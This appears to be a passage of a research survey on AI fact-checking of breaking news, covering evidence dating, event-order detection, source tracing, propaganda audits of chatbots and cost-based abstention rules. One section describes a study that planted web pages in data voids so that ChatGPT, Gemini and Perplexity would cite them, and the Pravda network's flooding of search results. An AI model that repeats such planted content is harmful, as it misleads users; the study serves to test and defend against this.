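The program found a usable date on the page itself for only two items in five. If a page had several dates of the same kind, the program kept the earliest. Lu and Setiawan did not check a sample of the dates by hand, so the error rate for the dates is unknown.

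An article in TIME, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026), shows why the order matters. Its web address contains 2026/09/10, and its metadata give a publication time of 18:07 UTC that day. But a version of the page for AI agents has an advertisement above the article with the line "Last updated: July 2026". A program that used the first date in the text would date the article two months too early. The web address is reliable but gives only the day, so a system for breaking news also needs the time from the metadata, converted to a single time zone.

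An archive snapshot shows only the latest date on which a page could have appeared. If the snapshot is older than the claim, the page existed before the claim. If it is newer, the page may have appeared before or after the claim, and Lu and Setiawan left such pages out of their point-in-time evidence. Of the 1,337 claims that had any point-in-time evidence, only 27 depended on a snapshot. In their main test, the program could not place any evidence before the claim for 54% of claims, although some of that evidence had probably been online in time. Search engines' date filters do not solve this problem because they let later pages through.

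A live system can date evidence more accurately by keeping its own records. If it checks the dam authority's website every two minutes and first finds the statement at 11:30, the statement appeared between 11:28 and 11:30, whatever date the page shows.

### Ranking evidence by date

Once pages are dated, a system can use the dates to decide which evidence to weigh most. *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking* (Allein, Augenstein and Moens, 2020) tested four rules for doing this. One example is a claim from 16 March 2018 that a federal judge had thrown out election results in Pennsylvania because of voter fraud. The table shows how each rule ranks four search results for that claim.

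| Date of result | Days from claim | Newest first | Newest first, none after the claim | Closest to the claim | Closest to the other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2018 | −3 | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| 16 March 2018 | 0 | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| 19 February 1994 | −8,791 | 4th | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| 19 June 2018 | +95 | 1st | Excluded | 3rd | 3rd |

The newest result is about a trial in Kansas City, so ranking the newest first puts an irrelevant page at the top. The two results from March largely repeat the claim. Ranking results by how close they are in date to the claim can therefore favour copies of a rumour over independent evidence.

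Allein and colleagues trained three small models to rank evidence by these rules while learning to give verdicts. They used MultiFC, a set of 34,924 claims from 26 fact-checking websites with up to ten search results each. No single rule helped all three models. When they chose the best rule for each website, average accuracy rose by 3.6 to 8.5 percentage points, to between 59% and 63%.

Those gains are probably overstated. Allein and colleagues say they chose the rules on separate development data, yet for one of the models the chosen rule was also the best on the test data for many of the websites, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The average also gives every website equal weight, and some had so few test claims that a single claim could change their score by a sixth. On claims from Snopes, the same model's accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 56.6%. The idea that relevance depends on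 time remains more useful than the rules, since a current system can give a language model the dates to use along with the content.

### Comparing the order of events

Some claims are false only because they put real events in the wrong order. *ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a claim implying that Russia and Ukraine held a series of ceasefire talks in March 2023, around the time of bombardments that month. The talks took place in February 2022, but a system that checks one event at a time would label the claim "supported" because both the talks and the bombardments happened.

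Earlier methods used time more loosely. A 2023 system by Allein and others placed claims and evidence on a shared timeline by sorting their publication dates into periods of fixed length. Barik and colleagues object that this method ignores words such as "before" and "after". *Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* (2024) describes a system that searches for sentences close to the claim in meaning and time, then uses a language model to produce the verdict.

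ChronoFact builds one timeline from the claim and another from the evidence:

1. It extracts the events in both, with any dates attached to them.
2. It compares each claim event with each evidence event by wording, overall meaning and date, and averages the three scores.
3. It judges whether the best matches support each claim event.
4. A language model sorts the events by time, and a trained component judges whether the two orders agree.
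5. A final component combines these judgements into a verdict.

Training pushes the probability that a claim is "supported" towards the lowest probability of support among its events and their order. If three events have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, but their order has only 0.20, the target for the claim is 0.20.

Barik and colleagues built most of their test from facts in Wikidata, a public database. They had GPT join several facts about a person or organisation into a claim, and changed the order of the facts to make false claims. On 3,735 such claims, their system, ChronoFact, had a macro-F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.634 for the best earlier system. On real claims involving time, ChronoFact scored 0.657 and GPT-4o scored 0.531.

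The comparison of orders explains much of the first gain but little of the second. When Barik and colleagues removed the comparison, the score fell from 0.855 to 0.769 on the constructed claims, but only from 0.657 to 0.644 on the real ones. ChronoFact had also been trained on claims of each type, but GPT-4o had not. In a sample of 50 errors on the constructed claims, 82% involved claims without explicit dates, which posts about breaking news often lack too.

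Whole articles can mislead in the same way. In *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (October 2026), Wang, Gao and colleagues introduced ChronoFake, a set of 30,706 generated articles about real events from Wikipedia. In 9,925 of them, the order of events is false. About half of the true articles tell events in order and the rest use flashbacks, so a detector that flagged every article that jumps back in time would wrongly flag about half of the true ones.

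The detector DelSA uses a language model to list the events in an article and the order the article implies. It then searches Wikipedia for candidate evidence for each event. The language model scores every candidate on six points, such as whether it describes the same action and whether it fits the period, and a small trained network picks the best one. During training, the language model also writes rules for choosing evidence, based on choices that corrected a verdict or made it wrong. DelSA sorts the events by the dates in the chosen evidence and compares each event's position in that order with its position in the article's implied order.

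One article about a post office in Ebor, Australia, implied that it closed, reopened and then first opened. According to the evidence, it opened in 1868, closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910. Subtracting each event's position in the article's implied order from its position in the evidence gives +1 for the closure, +1 for the reopening and −2 for the opening. A true article would give zero for every event, even if it used flashbacks, as long as the language model interpreted them correctly.

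DelSA classified 89.2% of ChronoFake articles correctly, compared with 81.9% for DRES, the best of the other detectors. DRES reads only the article, without looking up evidence, yet it did far better than the roughly 67% it would get by always answering "real". The false articles therefore probably contain clues in their wording, or describe events in an order that is implausible even without outside evidence. When trained only on two ordinary fake-news datasets, DelSA classified 69.7% of ChronoFake articles correctly, barely better than always answering "real". DelSA also needs evidence that states the dates, and for a new event that evidence may not exist until the order of events is already well known.

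### Evidence from then and now

A simpler approach is to collect evidence for both the claim date and the present. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim into parts and lists the original sources that could settle each one. It then queries Google's AI Mode, a search service that summarises results, for timestamped information about the claim date and for current information. A language model with 27 billion parameters judges each part against the resulting chronological list. If any part is judged false, the system labels the whole claim false. In a test on conversations, the process took about six seconds per claim.

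With this evidence, accuracy on AVeriTeC was 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for the same system with the dataset's own evidence. The gains on two other datasets were 1.9 and 0.5 points. Before these comparisons, Eldifrawi and colleagues had removed every claim for which three language models, given the new evidence, agreed on a verdict that contradicted the dataset's label. Removing these claims, which made up 57 of AVeriTeC's 500 test claims, alone raised accuracy from 78.0% to 88.0%. The further gain of 1.4 points is about six claims.

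Removing those claims also hid cases in which newer evidence may have misled the models. One claim, labelled true in the dataset, was that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks were not effective in protecting the public from the coronavirus. The new evidence, from 2021, described early statements that discouraged the public from wearing masks and officials' later reversal of this advice. All three models then classified the claim as false, but the reversal does not change what the Surgeon General said earlier. However, three human annotators mostly preferred the new evidence in a sample of 100 removed items, so many of the old labels may have been out of date. Eldifrawi and colleagues therefore offer a sensible way to gather evidence, but little proof that it improves verdicts. To use it safely, a system has to decide which date the claim is about before it looks at the newer half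 of the list.

### Facts that expire

Some facts are true only for a time. On the morning of the Caracas raid, Perplexity answered that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", which was correct for that date but no longer current.

How quickly evidence expires depends on the fact. If a fact changes on average once every T hours, and the changes come at random, the chance that a report t hours old is still current is

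e^(−t/T).

Suppose the casualty count after a disaster changes every two hours on average. If the changes come at random, a three-hour-old report has a 22% chance of being current. For a 95% chance, the report must be less than about six minutes old. For an office that changes hands every four years on average, the limit is about 75 days. Real changes are less random, since many offices change hands after elections, so a known election or handover date is a better guide than an average.

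Casualty counts from different times can differ without conflicting. If the police report 12 deaths at 10:00 and 15 at 11:00, both counts can be right for their time. The claim "12 people have died" becomes false as the number rises, unless it is worded as "at least 12 people have died".

Outdated figures can also mislead by leaving out the latest period. In *TSVer*, Strong and Vlachos (2025) check a claim Boris Johnson made in 2021 against figures for British emissions and economic growth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the figures for 1990 to 2019 and found that they supported the claim. Human annotators included 2020, when the pandemic struck, and reached the opposite conclusion.

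States United's *AI and Elections* points out that voting deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ among US states, counties and precincts and change with every election. Old rules remain online, and an answer based on the wrong year's rules can make a voter miss a deadline.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a large test before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit commissioned a firm to enter common Google searches into seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to such questions were outdated or wrong, compared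 with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

These figures combine outdated answers with other errors, so they do not show how much of the problem is due to dates. Another study, which Nix describes, found that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, but that figure includes answers that were only incomplete.

A better test of expired facts would concentrate on rules that have just changed. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) partly does this. ISD, which studies extremism and online manipulation, asked six models 2,400 questions about ten states. It chose the states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or might soon do so.

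Filtering by publication date does not solve the problem, because a page from 2022 may still give the current rule and a page from last week may describe the previous election. The system needs to identify which election the rule applies to. One remedy is to take such facts from a regularly updated source. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would show voting information from Democracy Works, an election-information organisation, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. The same method would work for office-holders if a maintained list gave the start and end of each term.

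### When the date itself misleads

A missing date is the easiest dating problem to notice. Lu and Setiawan found that social media posts and paywalled pages often lacked a recoverable date, and posts are usually the first evidence of an event. If a program substitutes today's date, an old post about a flood will look recent. It is safer to leave the date blank and record when the system first retrieved the page, as an upper bound on the publication date.

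Silent edits are harder to detect because the publication date stays the same. If the dam authority replaced "the dam is intact" with "we are assessing the dam" at 14:00 but left the time at 11:30, a system that read the page afterwards would conclude that the authority had never ruled out a failure that morning. The modification date may show that the page changed, but not what changed. A system can identify the change by saving the text at every visit and comparing the versions. Each verdict should link to the version it was based on.

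Old footage reposted with a new caption has a genuine posting date but a false event date. The video in the first Norvik post went online at 09:00, which shows only that someone filmed it before then. A copy that predates this morning's events would prove that the video does not show them. Failing to find such a copy does not prove that the video is new, because an earlier copy may be private or missing from the search index.

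News sites also republish agency reports under new dates. For example, a local site might republish the 10:00 report that the dam authority is still checking, but date it 12:15. A system that relies on the newest page would go back from "refuted" to "not enough evidence", although no new information had appeared since 11:30. The system can avoid this by comparing the texts, grouping the copies and giving each group the date of its earliest copy.

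## Judging sources when reliable reports are scarce

Dating and grouping pages shows which report came first and which pages copied it, but not whether the report is true. Most systems treat retrieved pages as trustworthy, which is risky early in an event, when most of those pages may repeat the same rumour.

### Twenty copies, one report

Suppose that after days of heavy rain the chance that the dam at Norvik has failed is 1%, which means odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a post like the one at 09:00 is five times as likely to appear if the dam has failed as if it is intact. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The post multiplies the odds by five:

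1/99 × 5 = 5/99, which is a probability of 5/104, or 4.8%.

A system that treats each copy as a new report multiplies the odds by five for each one. The probability reaches 86% after three copies and nearly 100% long before the twentieth. But people share an alarming video whether or not it is genuine. If a copy is equally likely in both cases, it multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 4.8%, so the original and its twenty copies count as one independent report.

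| Evidence | Odds of failure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The 09:00 post | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| The post and twenty copies, counted as 21 reports | 5²¹ to 99 | Over 99.99% |
| The post and twenty copies, counted as one report | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| The post and a second witness who filmed the dam from the other bank | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| The post and the dam authority's statement that the dam is intact | 5 to 4,950 | 0.1% |

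The last row assumes that the authority is 50 times as likely to call the dam intact when it is intact as when it is not, so its one statement outweighs the video and all its copies.

Small errors in weighting also compound. If the system multiplies the odds by 1.05 for each copy instead of by 1, twenty copies raise the probability from 4.8% to 11.8%.

### Data voids

A data void is a search topic with few reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the results. Breaking news creates data voids because people start searching for a place or a name before reporters have published anything about it. Whoever publishes first supplies most of the results, helped by search engines' preference for recent pages. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. False claims that left-wing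 groups were responsible appeared online before any official information, and searches for the town's name brought them up.

Guerra and colleagues also tested how chatbots handle data voids. They created 56, some modelled on breaking news, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page turned up in 31% of answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only about a quarter of those answers carried a warning, and asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. The questions contained terms used on the planted pages, so the 31% applies to people already looking for the topic.

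When only blogs and unfamiliar sites cover a story, a page of search results lets readers see this, but a chatbot can hide it by turning the same pages into a confident paragraph with citations. One defence is to give no answer. Google says it withholds AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on some "rapidly evolving" topics (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). A fact-checking system can similarly return "not enough evidence" when all the pages it finds lead back to one unverified report.

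### Ratings and background checks

The quickest way to judge a page is to look up its website in a list of ratings. NewsGuard (2025) sells such ratings and has data on more than 35,000 news and information sources. Media Bias/Fact Check, a US organisation, publishes ratings with written explanations by volunteers.

A rating sums up an outlet's past record, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular report is accurate in the first hour of an event. In the Twitter study by Zubiaga and colleagues, well-regarded news organisations also posted rumours that proved false. Results can also depend on the rating scheme. An earlier study that used Media Bias/Fact Check's categories found that AI Overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search results did. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a numerical score for each website and found the opposite, although they also used different searches.

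A media background check is a short text that rates an outlet and gives reasons for the rating. It covers who owns and funds the outlet, its political leaning and which fact-checks it has failed. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) describes a store of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, which lets language models write these checks without paid searches. The model first writes what it can about the outlet without searching. A search then finds documents on topics such as funding and ownership, a second model extracts the relevant passages, and the first model adds them to its text.

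The resulting checks leave out most of what a person would include. Without the store, GPT-4o mini's checks contained 28.3% of the facts in Media Bias/Fact Check's own texts; with it, they contained 29.9%. GPT-5 mini's share rose from 24.8% to 27.8% with the store, but its error rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. One of the eight models did slightly worse with the store.

The checks were least informative for local newspapers, which are often the first to reach a flood or a crash. Nichols and colleagues rated how informative each check was on a scale from 0 to 3, and the checks on 71% of the local outlets in their sample scored 1 or less. One check included the statement that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check. That is probably true of many small newspapers, because few people fact-check them. A newsroom can partly solve this problem by writing its own checks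 on the outlets in its region in advance, since ownership and track record rarely change during an emergency.

### Tracing a report and confirming it

Tracing looks past the outlet to the origin of the report. For each page, a system or a journalist can take these steps:

1. Follow the links and attributions back to the earliest source.
2. Open that source and check that it contains the claim.
3. Find out how the source knows, for instance from being there, from a document or from someone else's post.
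4. Group the pages by origin, and count the origins.

The second step matters because attributions can be false. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine never published such a report, and the claim came from a video that impersonated it. ChatGPT did better on a question about an online petition against Taiwan's president, noting that the reported signature counts appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

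Reposting can also hide where an article came from. In *Talking points*, an investigation for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that ChatGPT had cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. A rating for the Azerbaijani site would not reveal that RT wrote the article.

Even a genuine link may not support the sentence next to it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected AI Overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the cited pages. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, though some of that 7.0% may have had support in text that the researchers' program could not retrieve. A source's credibility was only weakly related to whether it supported the claim, so a system has to check both.

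Requiring independent confirmation means withholding "supported" or "refuted" until sources with separate knowledge of the event agree. Two reporters who phoned the same police spokesperson count as one source, even if they write separate articles. A fixed rule of two independent sources can still be too weak. In the Norvik example, two independent witnesses raised the probability of a dam failure to only 20%, because dams seldom fail and the witnesses were not very reliable.

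These methods differ most in how they treat an unknown source that is right. The real breach at Norvik happened at 05:40 on the second day, and a news agency confirmed it at 08:00. Suppose an engineer posted photographs from the dam at 05:50, and a new local website reported the breach at 06:15.

| Method | The engineer | The new website |
|---|---|---|
| Counting pages | Outnumbered by the previous day's reports that the dam was intact | Outnumbered in the same way |
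| Website rating | Rates the social media platform, which tells nothing about the engineer | Has no rating, so the system ignores it or guesses |
| Background check | Finds little or no public record | Produces a vague text |
| Tracing | Identifies a possible first-hand witness | Gives it credit if its reporter saw the breach, but not if it copied the engineer |
| Independent confirmation | Withholds "supported" until another source confirms the breach | Counts as a second source if it did its own reporting |

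A system that relied on ratings would prefer the dam authority's statement from the day before and keep answering "refuted" until 08:00. With tracing, the engineer's photographs would be reason enough to change the verdict to "not enough evidence" at 05:50 and to alert a journalist. If the website's reporter had seen the breach too, the journalist might be able to confirm it well before the news agency did.

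The same openness would help a hoaxer who posed as an engineer and also set up a fake website. Before counting the engineer and the website as two sources, someone has to establish that they are run by different people and that the photographs show Norvik that morning. Ratings are therefore more useful for deciding how much confirmation a report needs than for deciding which reports to ignore.

### Faked pictures and rewritten reports

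A fake picture can show a real event. On 3 January 2026, AI-generated pictures of Nicolás Maduro under guard were spreading on social media while ChatGPT was denying that US forces had captured him. The European Broadcasting Union's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes how journalists working with the EBU showed that the pictures were fake.

The most widely shared picture looked like a photograph of a television screen, an effect that makes AI-generated images harder to detect. The journalists found a clearer copy and checked it with SynthID, a Google program that looks for hidden watermarks in images made with Google's AI tools. It found the watermark in small parts of that copy and in large parts of several other pictures. The journalists also compared the insignia and aircraft with verified reports. President Trump later published a photograph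 of Maduro in a grey tracksuit, but he wore different clothes in the fakes.

"US forces captured Maduro" and "this picture shows his capture" are separate claims, so exposing the picture did not refute the capture.

Finding a watermark in an image is strong evidence that someone used a particular company's AI tool, but finding none shows little, because the image may come from another tool or may have lost its watermark in editing. It therefore helps to compare the image with other evidence. Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector identified a picture of heavy damage to a tower in Saudi Arabia as made with OpenAI's tools, and that the picture did not match official images of recent attacks.

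According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what the organisation checks. AI search tools do not reliably recognise them. The Independent's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information* reports on an earlier Full Fact investigation in which AI summaries in Google's image search failed to identify some inauthentic images and misdescribed others.

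Language models can alter written reports in a similar way. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) describes a method for producing hard test cases. A language model changes some of the facts in a real news article while keeping the style and context. A detector that can search for evidence assesses the result, and the model uses that feedback to write a more plausible version. After several rounds, the researchers keep the most deceptive version.

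These fakes are hard to detect because most of their content is true. If someone took a real report that the Norvik authority was inspecting the dam and added an evacuation order, a search would confirm the place, the time and the inspection, so a system that judged the article as a whole could easily accept the order too. A system that split the article into claims and looked for the order on the authority's website would find no support for it. *RADAR* (2026), unrelated to the video method of the same name, instead trains a detector against a model that keeps rewriting real articles. A detector trained this way still needs a source to check the altered detail against, and early in an event there may be none.

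### The Pravda network

Some publishers deliberately fill search results with false claims. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard found at least 207 provably false claims on its sites. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on such claims in early 2025, they repeated them in about a third of their answers.

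NewsGuard's explanation was "LLM grooming", which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they enter chatbots' training data or search results. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. In April 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

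When chatbots cited the network, they were almost always answering narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite it when they have little else to cite, and that the volume of its content has not corrupted their answers more generally. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

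The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a network that publishes on every subject will have a page ready whenever a data void opens. Flooding can therefore work through data voids, and articles in Lawfare and Riddle make versions of this argument. The 416 answers also come from just 13 questions, and citations show only what a chatbot's search returned, so they cannot show whether the articles influenced the model's training. Some developers take precautions anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers removed the network's sites from the training data.

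Later evidence also points to a scarcity of reliable sources. In the ISD investigation, Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links to the Pravda network. Such sources appeared 11% of the time when questions were neutral and 24% of the time when they demanded pro-Russian material. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

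Blocking the network's known sites is easy and sensible for a fact-checking system, but the same material can still arrive through other websites, as the RT article did. The system therefore still has to trace where a report came from.

### What the chatbot audits measured

NewsGuard has audited chatbots regularly since 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, it tests them on false claims in the month the claims are spreading, using three kinds of prompt: an innocent question, a prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt from a user who wants to spread it.

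NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of AI answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard links to the introduction of live web search. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of more than 28% for January 2026. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) covers a separate NewsGuard audit of pro-China falsehoods.

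In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how six chatbots responded to 15 false narratives spread by China, Iran or Russia. They asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative. In the results, published in August, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

| Audit | Chatbots | False claims tested | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
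|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 | In the news that month | Repeating the claim | 18% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | In the news that month | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | 10 Western | Pro-China | Not debunking the claim | 24% |
| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | 7 Chinese | Pro-China | Not debunking the claim, often by refusing to answer | 53% |
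| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | State-backed, up to seven months old | Not fully debunking the claim | About 25% |

These figures do not form a trend. Even the first two rows, the most alike, are hard to compare because of the refusals. Chatbots debunked 51% of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so they gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. NewsGuard also reports a broader failure rate that includes refusals, which fell from 49% to 35%. Whether chatbots got better or worse depends on how much more harmful a falsehood is than a refusal. In breaking news a falsehood is much more harmful, because a refusal is at least close to a verdict of "not enough evidence".

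The failure rate in the NPR test depends just as much on how failure is defined. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that only 12 of the 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed to challenge the narrative at all. Most of the other answers that fell short were muddled. Meta AI's answer about *Le Point*, for example, affirmed the false report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The failure rate is therefore 7% counting only those 12 answers, or about 25% counting every answer that fell short.

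The claims also differed in age. Some narratives in the NPR test had been circulating since December 2025, which left months for debunks to appear. NewsGuard's monthly audits come closer to breaking news, but they are also harder because they include a third kind of prompt, from users who want to spread falsehoods.

NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a page of search results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood, and 18 of 120 pages (15%) failed. AI summaries above the results failed more often, although Google's, unlike Bing's, mostly debunked the claims.

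Google objected that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The second objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users see propaganda. It matters less for fact-checking, which routinely deals with rare and disputed claims.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells data for training AI models and building safeguards into them, and audits that show chatbots relying on bad sources help it market that data. Its figures may still be accurate, and NewsGuard offers researchers recent prompts for their own tests. NPR did its own analysis but relied on NewsGuard for the narratives and the fact-checks.

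### Answers before and after a fact-check

Full Fact ran a test closer to the situation in the first hours of an event. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It did not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

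Of the 39 errors, 33 came before the relevant fact-check was published, and most of those concerned pictures or videos. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, but all three gave the correct answer once the fact-check was online. Of the six errors after publication, five repeated an earlier mistake. The only new one came from Grok, which withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

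The improvement can't be credited entirely to Full Fact, because other outlets may have published corrections in the meantime. But the chatbots often cited its articles, and other studies also link fact-checks to better chatbot performance. Abu-Fadel reports that in the research by Wack and others, models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. The best setup reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

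OpenAI and Google both replied that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images, which may have kept the models from examining the pictures. Google also said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. By then Gemini could find Full Fact's articles online, so the retest does not show how it would have answered before they appeared.

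## Giving a verdict before the facts are settled, and revising it

In Full Fact's test, most of the chatbots' errors came before anyone had published a fact-check. At that stage a system can guess, or it can answer "not enough evidence" and revise the verdict when evidence arrives. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

### False, unconfirmed and disputed

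In everyday terms, a "refuted" claim is false, a claim with "not enough evidence" is unconfirmed, and a claim with "conflicting evidence" is disputed. At 09:00 the Norvik claim is unconfirmed. It would be disputed if the dam authority said the dam was intact while an engineer at the site reported water coming through the wall.

A probability alone doesn't show whether a claim is unconfirmed or disputed. A system might give a claim a 50% chance of being true because it has almost no evidence, or because two good sources contradict each other. In the first case, readers need to know what evidence is missing, and in the second, they need to know who says what. The system should therefore store the evidence for each side along with the probability.

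A lack of reports is evidence against a claim only to the extent that someone would have reported it by now if it were true. In the earlier calculation for Norvik, the first post put the odds that the dam had failed at 5 to 99, a probability of 4.8%. Let q be the probability that the system would have found a reliable report by now if the dam had failed. If reliable sources never report that an intact dam has failed, finding no such report multiplies the odds by 1 − q. The values of q in this table are invented.

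| Time since the post | q | Probability of failure if there is still no report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10% | 4.3% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 1.0% |
| 24 hours | 99% | 0.05% |

Silence after 20 minutes hardly changes the probability of a failure, but after a day it nearly rules one out, because a flood below a broken dam is hard to miss. For other claims, q can stay low for years. Documents showing that the mayor ignored warnings might never become public, so silence about them proves little.

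The value of q also depends on the search. If a system finds only half of the reports that exist, q after 24 hours is about 50% and the probability of failure is 2.5% instead of 0.05%. ChatGPT apparently had not searched at all when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, so its q was zero and its lack of reports was not evidence either way.

### A rule for abstaining

Suppose that a wrong verdict costs W, abstaining costs A and a right verdict costs nothing. If the system's best guess has probability c of being right, publishing it costs (1 − c)W on average. That is cheaper than abstaining when (1 − c)W < A, which means

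c > 1 − A/W.

If the penalty is W = 10 for a wrong verdict and A = 2 for abstaining, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.8. This is a form of Chow's rule (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require an exact probability. For example, the system should answer whether its confidence is 0.88 or 0.96. If the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for a wrong verdict, the threshold falls below 0.5 and a system choosing between "supported" and "refuted" never abstains.

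With these penalties, the rule gives a bad result for Norvik. At 09:00 the probability of a failure is 4.8%, so "refuted" has a 95.2% chance of being right. That is above the 0.8 threshold, so the system would call the claim false before anyone had looked at the dam.

The mistake lies in using one value of W for both kinds of error. A false alarm sends people out of their homes for nothing, but false reassurance could drown them. Suppose a wrong "supported" costs 10, a wrong "refuted" costs 1,000 and abstaining still costs 2. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the rule becomes:

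- Answer "supported" if p is above 1 − 2/10, or 80%.
- Answer "refuted" if p is below 2/1,000, or 0.2%.
- Otherwise answer "not enough evidence".

| Time | New evidence | Probability that the dam has failed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | One post with a video | 4.8% | Not enough evidence |
| 09:20 | Twenty copies | 4.8% | Not enough evidence |
| 10:00 | The authority says it is checking | 4.8% | Not enough evidence |
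| 11:30 | The authority says the dam is intact | 0.1% | Refuted |
| 05:50 next day | An engineer's photographs | 9% | Not enough evidence |
| 06:15 next day | A local reporter's own account | 50% | Not enough evidence |
| 08:00 next day | A news agency's confirmation | 99% | Supported |

The probabilities for the first day come from the earlier example, with the added assumption that, whether or not the dam had failed, the authority would say it was checking. The second day restarts at 1% because the question is now whether the dam failed overnight. The photographs and the reporter's account are each ten times as likely if it did, and the agency's confirmation is a hundred times as likely. The table leaves out the effect of silence, which would lower the figures for the first morning without changing any verdict.

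For a harmless rumour, where both errors carry a penalty of 10, the rule would still allow a verdict of "refuted" based on a low starting probability alone. But "refuted" is supposed to mean that evidence contradicts the claim, so a system can also require at least one piece of contrary evidence before giving that verdict.

### Whether the confidence can be trusted

The rule requires calibrated confidence, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts given 80% confidence, for example, turn out to be right. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. With W = 10 and A = 2, it will answer, with an average loss of 3 per answer, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 2. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice.

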